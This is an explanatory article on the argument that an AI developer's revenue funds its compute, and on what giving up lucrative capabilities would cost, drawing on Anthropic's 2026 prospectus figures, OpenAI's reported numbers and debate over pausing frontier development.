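# The revenue-to-compute flywheel and the cost to one AI developer of giving up lucrative capabilities

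## What is the argument that an AI developer cannot afford to give up what customers pay for?

Companies that build the most capable AI models need enormous amounts of computing power. They pay for it with revenue from customers and with money from investors who expect the number of customers to grow. Some of the abilities customers pay for may also be dangerous. For example, a model that writes software well can also help an attacker break into software. A cautious company might therefore want to hold such an ability back. The standard reply, known as the flywheel argument, is that a company that did this alone would earn less, attract less investment, buy less computing power and build weaker models, while its rivals kept selling the ability and took its customers.

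### What a developer sells and what it has to buy

A frontier developer is a company whose best model is among the most capable in the world at the time. Examples include OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Google. These companies mostly sell access to models that run in data centres. Customers send requests over the internet and pay a subscription or a price per unit of text. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar (2026), lists the company's offerings as subscriptions for consumers and workplaces, a free tier that earns money from advertising and shopping, and an interface that lets other firms build the models into their own software and pay by use. A lucrative capability is an ability that customers pay a lot of money for, such as writing software.

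In the AI industry, compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that AI models run on. Developers use compute for training, inference and capability research. During training, thousands of chips work for weeks or months to set a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Inference is running the finished model, mostly to serve customers. Capability research consists of experiments and training runs meant to produce stronger models. Many of those experiments never lead to a product.

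All three share one budget and largely the same machines. Chips that serve customers earn money now, while chips used for research earn nothing until there is a better model. Developers cannot move every machine freely between the two uses. Friar writes that OpenAI trains its frontier models on premium hardware and runs high-volume work on cheaper equipment.

### The loop and its premises

Friar describes a flywheel in which compute leads to stronger models, stronger models lead to better products and more users, and more users lead to more revenue. Then "revenue funds the next wave of compute and innovation", and the cycle compounds.

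Friar was explaining growth and did not discuss restraint. The flywheel argument applies the same loop to a loss of revenue, which needs its own evidence. OpenAI's compute and revenue each roughly tripled every year from 2023 to 2025, and Friar believes that more compute would have brought in customers faster. If so, compute was limiting revenue. The case against restraint also requires revenue to affect compute, and we cannot tell which drives the other just because both grew together.

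Set out in full, the argument has five premises, and each could turn out to be false.

1. A developer that gives up a lucrative capability while its rivals keep it earns less than it otherwise would. This fails if customers stay for the model's other abilities, or if the restraint attracts buyers who value caution. It also fails for a developer with more demand than chips, which can sell the freed capacity to someone else.
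2. Lower revenue means less investment. This fails if investors back a company for its technology or its staff, or if a parent company can pay from another business, as Google's can. A cash reserve delays the effect. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still holds $131 billion of it.
3. Less money means less compute. This fails if the supply of chips or electricity sets the limit and money does not. Long contracts also soften the effect for a while, since developers commit to capacity years ahead; Anthropic's commitments come to $895.4 billion, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Such contracts keep the machines coming when revenue dips. They keep the bills coming too, so a lasting shortfall could become a financial crisis before it became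 a shortage of chips.
4. Less compute means models that are weaker than the rivals' models. This fails if a developer can compensate with better methods, learn from what rivals publish, or move machines from serving customers to research.
5. Weaker models bring in still less revenue, and the loop starts again. This fails if most customers do not need the best model, or if changing supplier is enough trouble that they stay.

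Even if all five hold, they do not show how much a developer would lose. That depends on the loop gain, which is the further revenue lost in one turn of the flywheel for each dollar lost in the turn before. Suppose a developer gives up $1 billion of yearly revenue and the gain is 0.5. It loses a further $500 million in the first turn and $250 million in the next, and the total approaches $2 billion. In general, an initial loss *L* with a gain *g* below one leads to a total loss of *L*/(1 − *g*), so with a gain of 0.9 the total would be $10 billion. If the gain is one or more, the losses keep accumulating and the developer falls out of the frontier unless something outside the loop stops them. "Cannot afford" is a fair description when the gain is near or above one, but when the gain is low, a large company might decide to accept the loss.

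The speed of the loop also matters. Data centres take years to plan and build, so the loop works slowly when it depends on new construction, and a developer could reverse a mistaken decision to give up a capability before most of the damage occurred. The loop could work much faster through investors' expectations.

### Four things a developer can give up

A developer can show restraint by dropping a product line, not releasing a finished model, not training a capability it could have trained, or slowing its research. The argument's premises apply differently to each, though people who discuss restraint often treat it as a single act.

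Giving up a product line means refusing a use or a class of customer while keeping the model as it is. A developer might decline to carry advertising, or to sell for certain military purposes. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) recounts that Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance, and that President Trump then directed federal agencies to stop using them. The lost revenue bears on the argument's first premise, and it affects the quality of the models only through all the later steps. Freed computing capacity also helps most in this case, because the developer can give the same machines to other customers or to its own researchers.

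Withholding a finished model is different, because the developer has already paid to train it. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, notes that Anthropic's own release process allows it to delay a model, restrict access or keep it from general use. The company then loses the income while its computing bills continue, and Sharma suggests that boards ask their finance chief to model a 90-day delay before they approve any launch. But the developer's engineers can still use the model internally, even to build the next one, so the fourth premise is much weaker here. A short delay may only postpone revenue, if customers do not sign with a rival in the meantime.

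The flywheel argument is strongest against leaving a lucrative capability untrained, and coding is the clearest case. Claude now writes more than 80 per cent of the code that goes into Anthropic's codebase, according to company figures cited in the newsletter essay *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. A developer whose models could not program would lose the customers who pay for programming, and its researchers would lose a tool that their competitors had. But the argument gives a developer hardly any reason to keep a model's knowledge of how to make pathogens more dangerous, because reducing it would probably lose the developer few paying customers.

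Research speed is the only thing a developer can sacrifice without customers noticing at first. A developer that runs fewer experiments or waits between models keeps selling what it has and may even save money. The harm begins at the fourth premise, when rivals' models pull ahead, and revenue suffers only afterwards. The harm could still be severe if AI systems are doing much of the research, because each delay then also postpones the next model, which would have been a better research tool.

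### Who has made the argument

Anthropic has said more about the argument in public than OpenAI has, partly because it had to explain why a company whose stated purpose was safety should build frontier models at all. Former OpenAI researchers founded it in 2021. In a March 2023 essay, "Core Views on AI Safety", Anthropic argued that some safety problems show up only in the most capable systems, so studying them requires such systems. In a pitch to investors that leaked to TechCrunch that spring, the company predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up later. That prediction amounts to a bet that the loop gain described above is more than one.

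In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), now puts the case for founding the company differently. He stresses a "Race to the Top," in which a company shows that careful practices are possible and rivals copy them because job candidates and customers ask for them. He writes that a company in the lead can do more to improve its rivals' practices, but concedes that being ahead also accelerates the whole field.

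The clearest application of the argument came in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that governs how it handles the risks of stronger models. The first version, from September 2023, had committed the company to pause development if its models advanced beyond its ability to keep them safe. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment, as the critical blog post *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* recounts, and replaced it with goals that Anthropic publishes and grades itself against. According to the newsletter Memorandum, the company reasoned that safety commitments are hard to sustain when competitors do not face the same limits. Anthropic added that some future safeguards may be difficult or impossible without collective action across the industry, according to *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026), a blog post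 on its finances.

That reasoning mixes two claims. The flywheel argument is that a developer that stops alone falls behind. Anthropic also relies on the claim that a lone pause would remove little danger from the world while others carry on, which could be true even if the developer lost nothing by pausing. The current policy has a procedure for this second claim. Sharma reports that the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether a plan is safe enough. If their case relies heavily on the risks that other developers create anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of financially disinterested trustees, must both explicitly approve it.

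In June 2026 Anthropic called on AI companies, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models begin to build their own successors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*). It warned that a company that continues while others pause will probably take the lead. *Anthropic：高昂的计算成本是推动IPO的主因*, a Chinese report by Yang (杨) on the company's plans to list its shares, highlights this warning.

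By September, Anthropic had separated its unilateral commitments from those that depended on others. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed the company to giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, whatever its rivals did. Limits on the rate of progress would need coordination between companies and, in some forms, government support. Amodei argued that coordinated pacing would buy time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which implies that a developer pacing alone would sacrifice some.

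Anthropic took the same position with investors. The cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on October 26, describes the company as a public benefit corporation. Such a company must balance its stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people it affects, so its legal form allows it to give up revenue. Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that Anthropic will accept the evaluators unilaterally but will slow down only if the industry does. On Mowshowitz's reading, the company also expects to lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in "closing the loop", which means having its AI systems take over the work of improving AI.

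A month later Anthropic departed slightly from that position. It will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model for capability research. Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer so inadequate that it leaves him nearly speechless. Still, Anthropic gave up some research speed without waiting for anyone else, and the length of the delay gives some idea of how much the company thinks it can give up alone.

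### Whether the frontier is worth the price

The five premises don't establish what a developer should do. A company could accept them all, give up the dangerous capability and become smaller. The conclusion that it should not do so requires a sixth premise, that its place at the frontier does enough good to justify what it must build and sell to stay there. More than money is at stake. Anthropic itself warns in its prospectus, as Nolan reports, that the technology it sells could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

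Amodei defends the sixth premise by arguing that risk depends on how developers build AI, so a careful company at the front reduces the danger from everyone's models. Amodei considers stopping neither feasible nor desirable, since authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a long critique on the forum LessWrong, CA23 (2026) grants part of this defence, agreeing that commercial success is very useful for influencing policy and that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. However, Amodei weakens the premise by writing in a footnote that the Race to the Top still works to some extent, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in the lead. If so, a developer that slipped some months behind would lose only part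 of its influence, and the sixth premise would justify sacrificing much less to hold first place.

Critics dispute the premise. CA23 believes that Anthropic plans to build the most capable AI it can control and then use its lead for safety research, but expects that lead to be less than a month. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Eli Lifland holds that very low risk requires many years of slowdown, which no company's lead could provide. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement. Häggström compares the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who needs to stop the car and gains little by slowing down. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Mowshowitz takes the milder view that a company can be the best available option and still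 fall short of what the situation requires.

These critics mostly do not dispute the first five premises. Lifland even accepts a version of them for countries, saying that if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States should resume development, as slowly as it could without losing. One can therefore believe that a company loses a lot by holding back alone and still think it should do so, or that it should never have entered the race.

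The people who make the flywheel argument also profit from it. Friar's account of a compounding loop encourages investors to fund more compute. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* dwells on the fact that Anthropic published its case for an option to pause three days after confidentially submitting its draft prospectus on June 1, 2026. A company that promises to slow down once everybody else does gives up nothing in the meantime. Every developer can also use the same reasoning at once, and Memorandum compares this to how participants in arms races have always reasoned.

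The executives' interest in the argument doesn't make it false. Its premises concern customers, investors, chips and the performance of models, and anyone can check them against accounts and market data without trusting the executives. The executives may also be right, and they know their own companies' finances better than outsiders do. But their interest is a reason to examine how large they say the effect is, because an executive who knows that restraint would hurt the company has every incentive to say it would be ruinous. Companies are liable for false statements in a prospectus, which makes Anthropic's filing somewhat more credible. But that liability also encourages lawyers to list every risk they can think of, and almost every company lists losing to competitors.

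## How does revenue become computing power?

A developer pays for most of its computing capacity as it uses it, under contracts signed a year or more earlier. Suppliers have to believe that it will still be able to pay when the bills come due. Revenue covers the current bills, and growth in revenue gives shareholders, suppliers and lenders the confidence to put up capital for future ones. If revenue fell, the developer would have less cash within months, but it would feel its suppliers' loss of confidence only when it next tried to sign a contract.

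### What customers pay for

Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026 and added third-quarter figures in November, so anyone can compare its revenue with its spending on compute. Auditors have checked the figures for 2023 to 2025 but not for 2026.

| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure expense | Expense as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | about $0.4 billion | 1,056% |
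| 2024 | $386 million | about $2.4 billion | about 630% |
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | $7.3 billion | 160% |
| First half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | $8.9 billion | 55% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | 58% |

The 2023 ratio comes from 虎嗅网's *Anthropic 首次公开招股书* (2026), a Chinese analysis of the prospectus, and the third-quarter expense comes from 吕's *Anthropic更新招股书* (2026). The 2024 figures are approximate, based on the statement in Almazora's *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (2026) that the company spent roughly three times as much on compute in 2025 as in 2024.

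In 2023 Anthropic spent more than ten dollars on compute for every dollar it earned, so revenue cannot have paid for its early growth. Revenue began to cover that spending only in 2026. In the second quarter, compute cost 48 cents per dollar of revenue (Parekh, 2026, *AI*), and Anthropic made its first operating profit in the quarters it has published. Its operations brought in $3.93 billion of cash in the first half of the year, after compute and all other operating expenses, according to Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*. They had used $1.5 billion in the same period a year earlier.

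OpenAI's revenue still covered well under half of its costs in 2025, and investors had to make up the difference. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, summarises the company's accounts, which a journalist made public. They show $13.07 billion of recognised revenue and $34 billion of costs, close to half of which went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of compute.

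### Investors, suppliers and lenders

According to Parekh, Anthropic's financing brought in $110.8 billion in the first half of 2026, about 28 times the cash from its operations. Its cash and short-term investments rose from $20.3 billion at the end of 2025 to $131.7 billion at the end of June. So customers now pay for the compute Anthropic is using, while investors have supplied most of the cash reserve that backs the compute it has ordered. A fall in revenue would not take that reserve away, but it could make it harder to raise the next one.

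Some of Anthropic's investors also supply its computing power. Amazon bought $6.2 billion of notes convertible into Anthropic shares in 2023 and 2024 and about $5 billion of preferred shares in 2026, while Anthropic agreed to buy at least $110 billion of computing from Amazon. Google bought about $10 billion of the same preferred shares and has an even larger order from Anthropic. Broadcom, which helps supply Google's chips, has agreed to take up to $42 billion of convertible notes that Anthropic can use towards its lease payments. The chipmaker AMD will buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic stock and supply computing capacity that Anthropic expects to be worth more than $20 billion.

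Part of this money returns to the suppliers that invested it, so they are helping to finance their own sales. That gives them a reason to keep the customer in business through a bad year. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell their own AI models, so they might not mind seeing a rival shrink. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that they could put their own need for compute first.

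Anthropic has a credit line, but landlords, chip lessors and power developers borrow far more on the strength of its promise to pay them. Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, compares this to a store chain that signs a 20-year lease before the mall is built, which the mall's developer then uses to get a construction loan from a bank. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* mentions a lease of about $36 billion worth of chips that was in syndication, meaning the arranging banks were sharing out the loan among other lenders.

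Some lenders depend more on Anthropic's revenue than others. If Anthropic stopped paying for leased chips, the lessor could take them back. The people who finance a gas-fired power plant built for one group of data centres have no such fallback, and some of Anthropic's power contracts run for 20 years. These financiers have to judge whether a company that earned $41 million in 2023 will still be paying its bills in the 2040s.

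With this arrangement, Anthropic does very little of the construction spending itself. It spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. Cloud companies, landlords and lessors carry most of the capital expenditure, including the chips and other equipment, which Tully puts at about 80 per cent of a data centre's cost. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei roughly estimated that the industry was building 10 to 15 gigawatts of capacity that year and that each gigawatt cost $10 billion to $15 billion a year, for a total of $100 billion to $225 billion a year. A gigawatt is about the output of a large power station. Even Google, with its large advertising income, announced plans to raise $80 billion for its AI build-out, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*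 (2026).

Other companies own the buildings and chips, so when one developer stops renting them, the owner can look for another customer. While compute is scarce, that customer is most likely to be another AI developer. If only one developer gave up capacity, some of it might therefore go to its rivals.

Contracts link these sources of money. Anthropic arranges compute 12 to 18 months before it can use it, so suppliers have to act on a forecast of its revenue. Its minimum purchase commitments rose from $54.6 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion at the end of June 2026, and its leases that had not yet started rose from $50.2 billion to $321.4 billion. Its quarterly revenue grew nearly sixfold between the last quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, close to the growth in the commitments suppliers accepted. Amodei told Patel that a developer that used all its compute for training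 and served no customers could not raise money, sign compute deals or buy more compute for the next year.

### Which came first at OpenAI?

OpenAI's figures show compute and revenue rising together even more closely. Friar reports the company's computing capacity in gigawatts and its annual run-rate revenue, a projection that scales revenue from a recent short period up to a full year. Her revenue figure for 2025 is therefore much higher than the $13.07 billion in the accounts.

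| Year | Compute | Run-rate revenue | Revenue per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | $2 billion | $10 billion |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | $6 billion | $10 billion |
| 2025 | about 1.9 GW | over $20 billion | about $10.5 billion |

The table suggests that revenue buys compute but does not prove it. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals its data center capacity tripled to 1.9GW in 2025* (2026) treats the link roughly as proven, on the grounds that OpenAI ties its data-centre investment to growth. Friar does write that OpenAI commits capital "in tranches against real demand signals", so higher sales should lead it to order more machines.

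But if a shortage of machines was holding sales back, as Friar believes, the table would look the same even if investors had paid for every chip without looking at the sales figures. Better models could also have raised the figures in both columns by attracting customers and capital. Friar says that OpenAI has to commit to compute years in advance, so it must have ordered much of its 2025 capacity when its revenue was $2 billion or $6 billion. It could have based those orders on the revenue it expected, but not on what it went on to earn in 2025.

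Three yearly figures are not enough to distinguish between these explanations. Doing so would require a case where revenue fell for reasons unrelated to compute, or where compute ran short while demand did not fall.

Anthropic's figures show that revenue and compute spending need not grow together. Its compute expense grew fourfold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while its revenue grew almost fifteenfold. Between the first halves of the two years, the cost of serving customers rose 135 per cent, to $2.4 billion (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*), while revenue rose to 14 times its earlier level. Anthropic was therefore earning roughly six times as much from each dollar it spent on serving customers. Cheaper hardware may explain some of this, since the figures are in dollars and not in chips, but a lack of machines cannot have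 been the main limit on its sales in 2025. What the models could do, and what people would pay for it, must have mattered a great deal.

### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Published totals for Anthropic's compute commitments differ by hundreds of billions of dollars, partly because the company kept signing contracts during the autumn and partly because reporters counted different things. The newest total, $900.9 billion, comes from EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

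| Total | What it counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| $518 billion | Contracts with six partners in the September draft of the prospectus | Almazora |
| $542–567 billion | $417 billion of signed deals, plus an estimated $125–150 billion for capacity starting in 2028 to 2031 | Forlini |
| $630 billion | Seven service agreements and equipment leases | Tully |
| $475 billion or $750 billion | Cloud purchases alone, or cloud purchases and chip leases together | Kahn |
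| About $800 billion | Amounts for each compute partner, added up from the October prospectus | Parekh |
| $895.4 billion | The company's own total of purchase commitments and leases, from the amendment of November 2 | Rijo |
| $900.9 billion | Purchase and lease obligations in the amendment of November 10 | EconoTimes |

The $518 billion total shows how imprecise such sums can be. It consists of at least $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, $31.4 billion for Microsoft, $161.2 billion for the Broadcom leases, about $20 billion for AMD and up to $84.5 billion for Elon Musk's xAI. Forlini's range includes an estimate that Anthropic leaves out of its own table of commitments.

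These totals fall due over many years. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the 12 months after September 30, 2026, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, with the rest due by 2045. Sean (2026) explains in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, but pays only as they deliver it. If a data centre opens late, Anthropic therefore gets the capacity later and pays for it later.

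Some of Anthropic's contracts are easier to leave than others. If it spends less than it promised with Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference. It can cancel the Microsoft agreement only if Microsoft commits a serious breach and fails to fix it, and neither side can leave the Broadcom leases unless the other defaults. Anthropic can cancel most of its xAI spending with 90 days' notice. Almazora reports that about 80 per cent of the $518 billion was payable regardless of use, while Tully puts the share for the seven contracts at 70 per cent.

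吕 adds that $213.8 billion of the November total comes with termination rights or with conditions that must be met before the arrangement takes effect, such as the partner finding its own financing. These terms make some of the commitments less binding on Anthropic, but they also make the capacity less certain. If lenders lost confidence in AI, data centres could open late, be smaller or cost more, even while Anthropic's revenue was still healthy.

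### A short dip and a long one

Anthropic's customers have made no comparable promises to it. About 80 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June it had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, according to Kahn. Two customers accounted for nearly a quarter of its 2025 revenue.

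Over a short period this mismatch protects research. If a developer gives up a product and loses a tenth of its revenue for a year, its suppliers keep delivering the machines it has already contracted for, and its researchers may not notice. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue pace of about $68 billion a year, the loss would be around $7 billion. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. It could therefore absorb the loss without returning any chips.

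A long dip in revenue would be dangerous for Anthropic, and so would even a long period without growth. If revenue stayed at $68 billion a year, Anthropic would be about $26 billion short in the first year after paying $70.7 billion of commitments and about $23 billion of costs other than compute, excluding a large non-cash charge for donations. It could easily cover that gap. But the commitments average about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030, so the yearly gap would grow to about $72 billion, and Anthropic would use up its cash and credit around the middle of 2029. If revenue instead halved at once and stayed there, the money would last until the summer of 2028.

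By these rough sums, Anthropic needs about twice its present revenue to cover its commitments and other costs in the years up to 2030. The sums leave out termination rights, cost cuts, new sales of shares and the likelihood that payments start low and rise, all of which would give it more time. Anthropic tells investors, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly". A developer in this position can get into trouble without losing any customers if its revenue grows more slowly than it assumed when it signed its contracts. But Anthropic's revenue grew 47 per cent in the third quarter alone, so it could turn some business down and still double its revenue over a few years.

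In the third quarter Anthropic spent $5.0 billion, about half of its compute expense, on capacity under short-term commitments. Rijo quotes the company's statement that this "costs significantly more than comparable compute" under its multi-year deals. If revenue fell, Anthropic could let the short-term capacity go first. It would save a sum equal to almost 30 per cent of its quarterly revenue and stay solvent, but it would lose the machines within months. With long contracts it would keep the machines but put itself at financial risk, so the mix of the two largely determines how quickly a loss of revenue becomes a loss of compute.

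If suppliers would not sign long contracts with a developer because its revenue looked unreliable, the developer would have to pay the higher short-term price and would get fewer chips for the same money.

### Buying a year too early

Amodei explained to Patel why a developer cannot order as much compute as it hopes to need. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and was running at an annual rate of about $10 billion at the start of 2026. If that growth continued, the rate would reach $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027. Since data centres take a year or two to build or reserve, Anthropic would have to place its orders for 2027 long before it knew whether revenue would grow that fast.

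Amodei said that if the company ordered $1 trillion of compute a year, starting at the end of 2027, and revenue came in at $800 billion, nothing on earth could stop it from going bankrupt. He said the same would happen if revenue grew only fivefold a year, or if powerful AI arrived in mid-2028 when the company had planned for mid-2027. Amodei was confident about the technology but much less sure how soon customers would pay for it.

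Patel objected that a competitor might buy the trillion dollars' worth of compute anyway. Amodei agreed that this would give the competitor some advantage, but said it might go bankrupt before it could benefit, and that the gain from spending $1 trillion a year on compute instead of $300 billion was limited. His reply depends on the second point, because a developer might rationally accept a high risk of ruin if the extra compute brought a decisive lead.

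At a conference in December 2025, Amodei said that Anthropic plans for growth near the tenth percentile, a level it expects revenue to beat about nine times out of ten. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 ran at about $68 billion a year, almost seven times the rate at the start of the year. Anthropic had ordered too little computing capacity, and it made up some of the shortage with expensive short-term capacity, which helped turn its second-quarter profit into a third-quarter operating loss of $567 million. That loss was small for a company with over $100 billion in reserve, whereas ordering too much capacity could have put it out of business.

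A developer can give up a capability much more easily before it signs for compute than after. Before signing, it can lower its revenue forecast, order less and remain solvent, though smaller. If it discovers after signing that a capability is too dangerous, it has to make the payments without the revenue it expected. It will have some room to do this if it planned for poor growth, but none if it ordered for the best case.

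### How developers divide the machines

AI developers spend only part of their compute on making better models. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) collects estimates of that share from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources behind AI. OpenAI put about three quarters of its compute spending into research and development in 2024 and about half in 2025. Anthropic's share in 2025 was about 60 per cent.

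Gan also draws a more recent estimate from Anthropic's accounts. Paying customers took up at most 38 per cent of its compute spending in 2025 and at most 27 per cent in the first half of 2026, so at least 73 per cent went elsewhere in that half-year. That remainder includes research and model development, but also free users and the staff's own use of Claude, so the share for research alone could be much lower. These shares of spending may also differ from shares of computing power, because a dollar buys more computing on some machines than on others.

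The division of compute between research and customers can change quickly. Anthropic describes its compute as a single pool that it can direct to either, and Amodei told Patel that demand largely determines the division once a developer has bought its compute. In his round-number example, a developer pays $100 billion a year for compute and uses half for training. The other half serves customers who pay $150 billion, leaving a profit of $50 billion. If demand is higher than expected, more compute goes to customers and less to research, and profit rises. If demand is lower, research gets more compute, and the developer ends up with stronger models and less profit.

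This complicates the flywheel argument, at least in the short run. On Amodei's numbers, a developer that lost a third of its revenue would need only $33 billion of compute to serve its customers. It would make no profit, but its researchers could use $67 billion of compute instead of $50 billion. The lost revenue would hurt research only later, when the developer had less cash and warier investors to fund its next round of capacity.

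Giving up revenue would free far fewer machines at the real Anthropic than in that example. In one half-year, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion serving customers, who paid it $16.3 billion. On average, then, each $1 billion of revenue it gave up would free only about $150 million of compute. The other $850 million now helps pay for staff, research and future capacity. The more profitable a capability is, the more money the developer loses for every chip it gets back.

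The average may mislead, though, because Anthropic does not have enough compute for all its customers. It has told investors that demand has consistently exceeded supply, and Gan infers that it deliberately sells less than it could to keep machines for research. If so, Anthropic already gives up some revenue for research, and dropping one product might cost it only the difference between what that product's customers pay and what the customers waiting for machines would pay.

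## How do investors use revenue growth?

People who buy shares in an AI developer are mostly paying for profits they expect years from now. They forecast those profits from today's revenue, and the forecast depends heavily on how fast they think revenue will grow. A developer that gives up a lucrative capability can therefore lose a larger share of its market value than of its sales. A lower market value means the developer can raise less money for compute by selling new shares.

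### From a growth rate to a price

Investors commonly start by forecasting a company's free cash flow, the cash left after all costs, taxes and capital expenditure, in some future year. They estimate what a buyer would pay that year for a business producing that much cash. Then they discount that price, because money that may arrive in several years is worth less than money now.

In *Anthropic: The S-1 Expected to Price AI*, an analysis for the data company PitchBook, Rolfes (2026) calculated how much cash flow and revenue Anthropic would need to justify the $965 billion at which investors valued it in May 2026. Rolfes assumed a discount rate of 12 per cent a year and eventual cash flow growth of 3 per cent a year. On those assumptions, Anthropic would need $120 billion to $135 billion of free cash flow in 2030, and revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion, about seven to nine times its level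 at the time. If revenue reached only $250 billion to $350 billion, with the same profit margins, the company would be worth $550 billion to $875 billion.

A simplified example separates the effect of growth from the effect of revenue. Suppose a developer has revenue of $50 billion a year and, four years from now, will turn 30 per cent of its revenue into free cash flow. With Rolfes's two rates, a buyer at that point would pay about 11 times the yearly cash flow, which is 1/(0.12 − 0.03). Dividing that price by 1.12⁴ gives the value today. The example ignores any cash the company produces during the four years.

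| Case | Revenue now | Expected yearly growth | Revenue in year four | Value today | Money raised by selling 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restraint | $50 billion | 60% | $328 billion | $694 billion | $35 billion |
| A tenth less revenue | $45 billion | 60% | $295 billion | $625 billion | $31 billion |
| Slower growth | $50 billion | 50% | $253 billion | $536 billion | $27 billion |
| Both | $45 billion | 50% | $228 billion | $483 billion | $24 billion |

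The developer loses a tenth of its value if it loses a tenth of its revenue, but 23 per cent if its growth rate falls by ten percentage points, even though it has not yet lost any customers. The loss in value therefore depends heavily on which revenue the developer gives up. Dropping a mature product might reduce its value by little more than the product's share of sales, but dropping the product that investors expect to grow fastest could reduce both its revenue and its expected growth.

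In the slower-growth case, the developer could still raise $35 billion by selling 6.5 per cent of the company instead of 5 per cent. Its existing owners would bear the loss by holding a smaller share, and its compute budget would stay the same. Investment would fall only if the owners refused to sell that much, or if investors would not buy at any reasonable price.

### Valuations beside revenue

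Dividing a company's valuation by its yearly revenue gives a multiple, which is a rough measure of how much growth and profit investors expect.

| Developer and date | Valuation | Revenue at a yearly rate | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2025 | $183 billion | $5.6 billion | 33 |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | $380 billion | $14 billion | 27 |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | $965 billion | $47 billion | 21 |
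| Anthropic, November 2026, at the offer price | about $1.5 trillion | $68 billion | 22 |
| Anthropic, November 2026, after one day of trading | about $1.75 trillion | $68 billion | 26 |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | $852 billion | $25–33 billion | 26–34 |

The February and May revenue figures are run-rates that Anthropic announced and the blogger Willison (2026) collected. Rolfes estimated OpenAI's revenue. The other rows show one quarter's revenue multiplied by four. Fortune (2026) gives $183 billion as Anthropic's valuation in December 2025, but investors had agreed on that price in September. It is only about 20 times the year-end run-rate of $9 billion.

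The November rows come from Anthropic's stock-market listing, the largest ever. The company and a few existing shareholders sold about 980 million shares at $83 each, for roughly $81 billion. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic was also raising $26 billion at the same price from a private group that included Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia. The shares closed their first day, November 19, at $97.17. At that price, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (ABC News, 2026) values the company at $1.75 trillion, while *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) gives $1.3 trillion. The two articles presumably use different share counts. The lower figure would make the multiple 19.

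Anthropic's revenue grew about twelvefold between September 2025 and the listing, and its valuation grew eight- or ninefold. The valuation rose mostly because revenue did, while the multiple of revenue drifted down. Some decline is normal, since a company earning $68 billion a year cannot keep growing tenfold. Between February and May the multiple fell from 27 to 21 even as revenue more than tripled, which suggests that investors did not expect that pace to last. But the multiple rose again by the end of the first trading day, after growth had slowed, so it must also reflect other things, such as a shortage of AI shares. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that week that demand for such shares far exceeded supply, as Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*.

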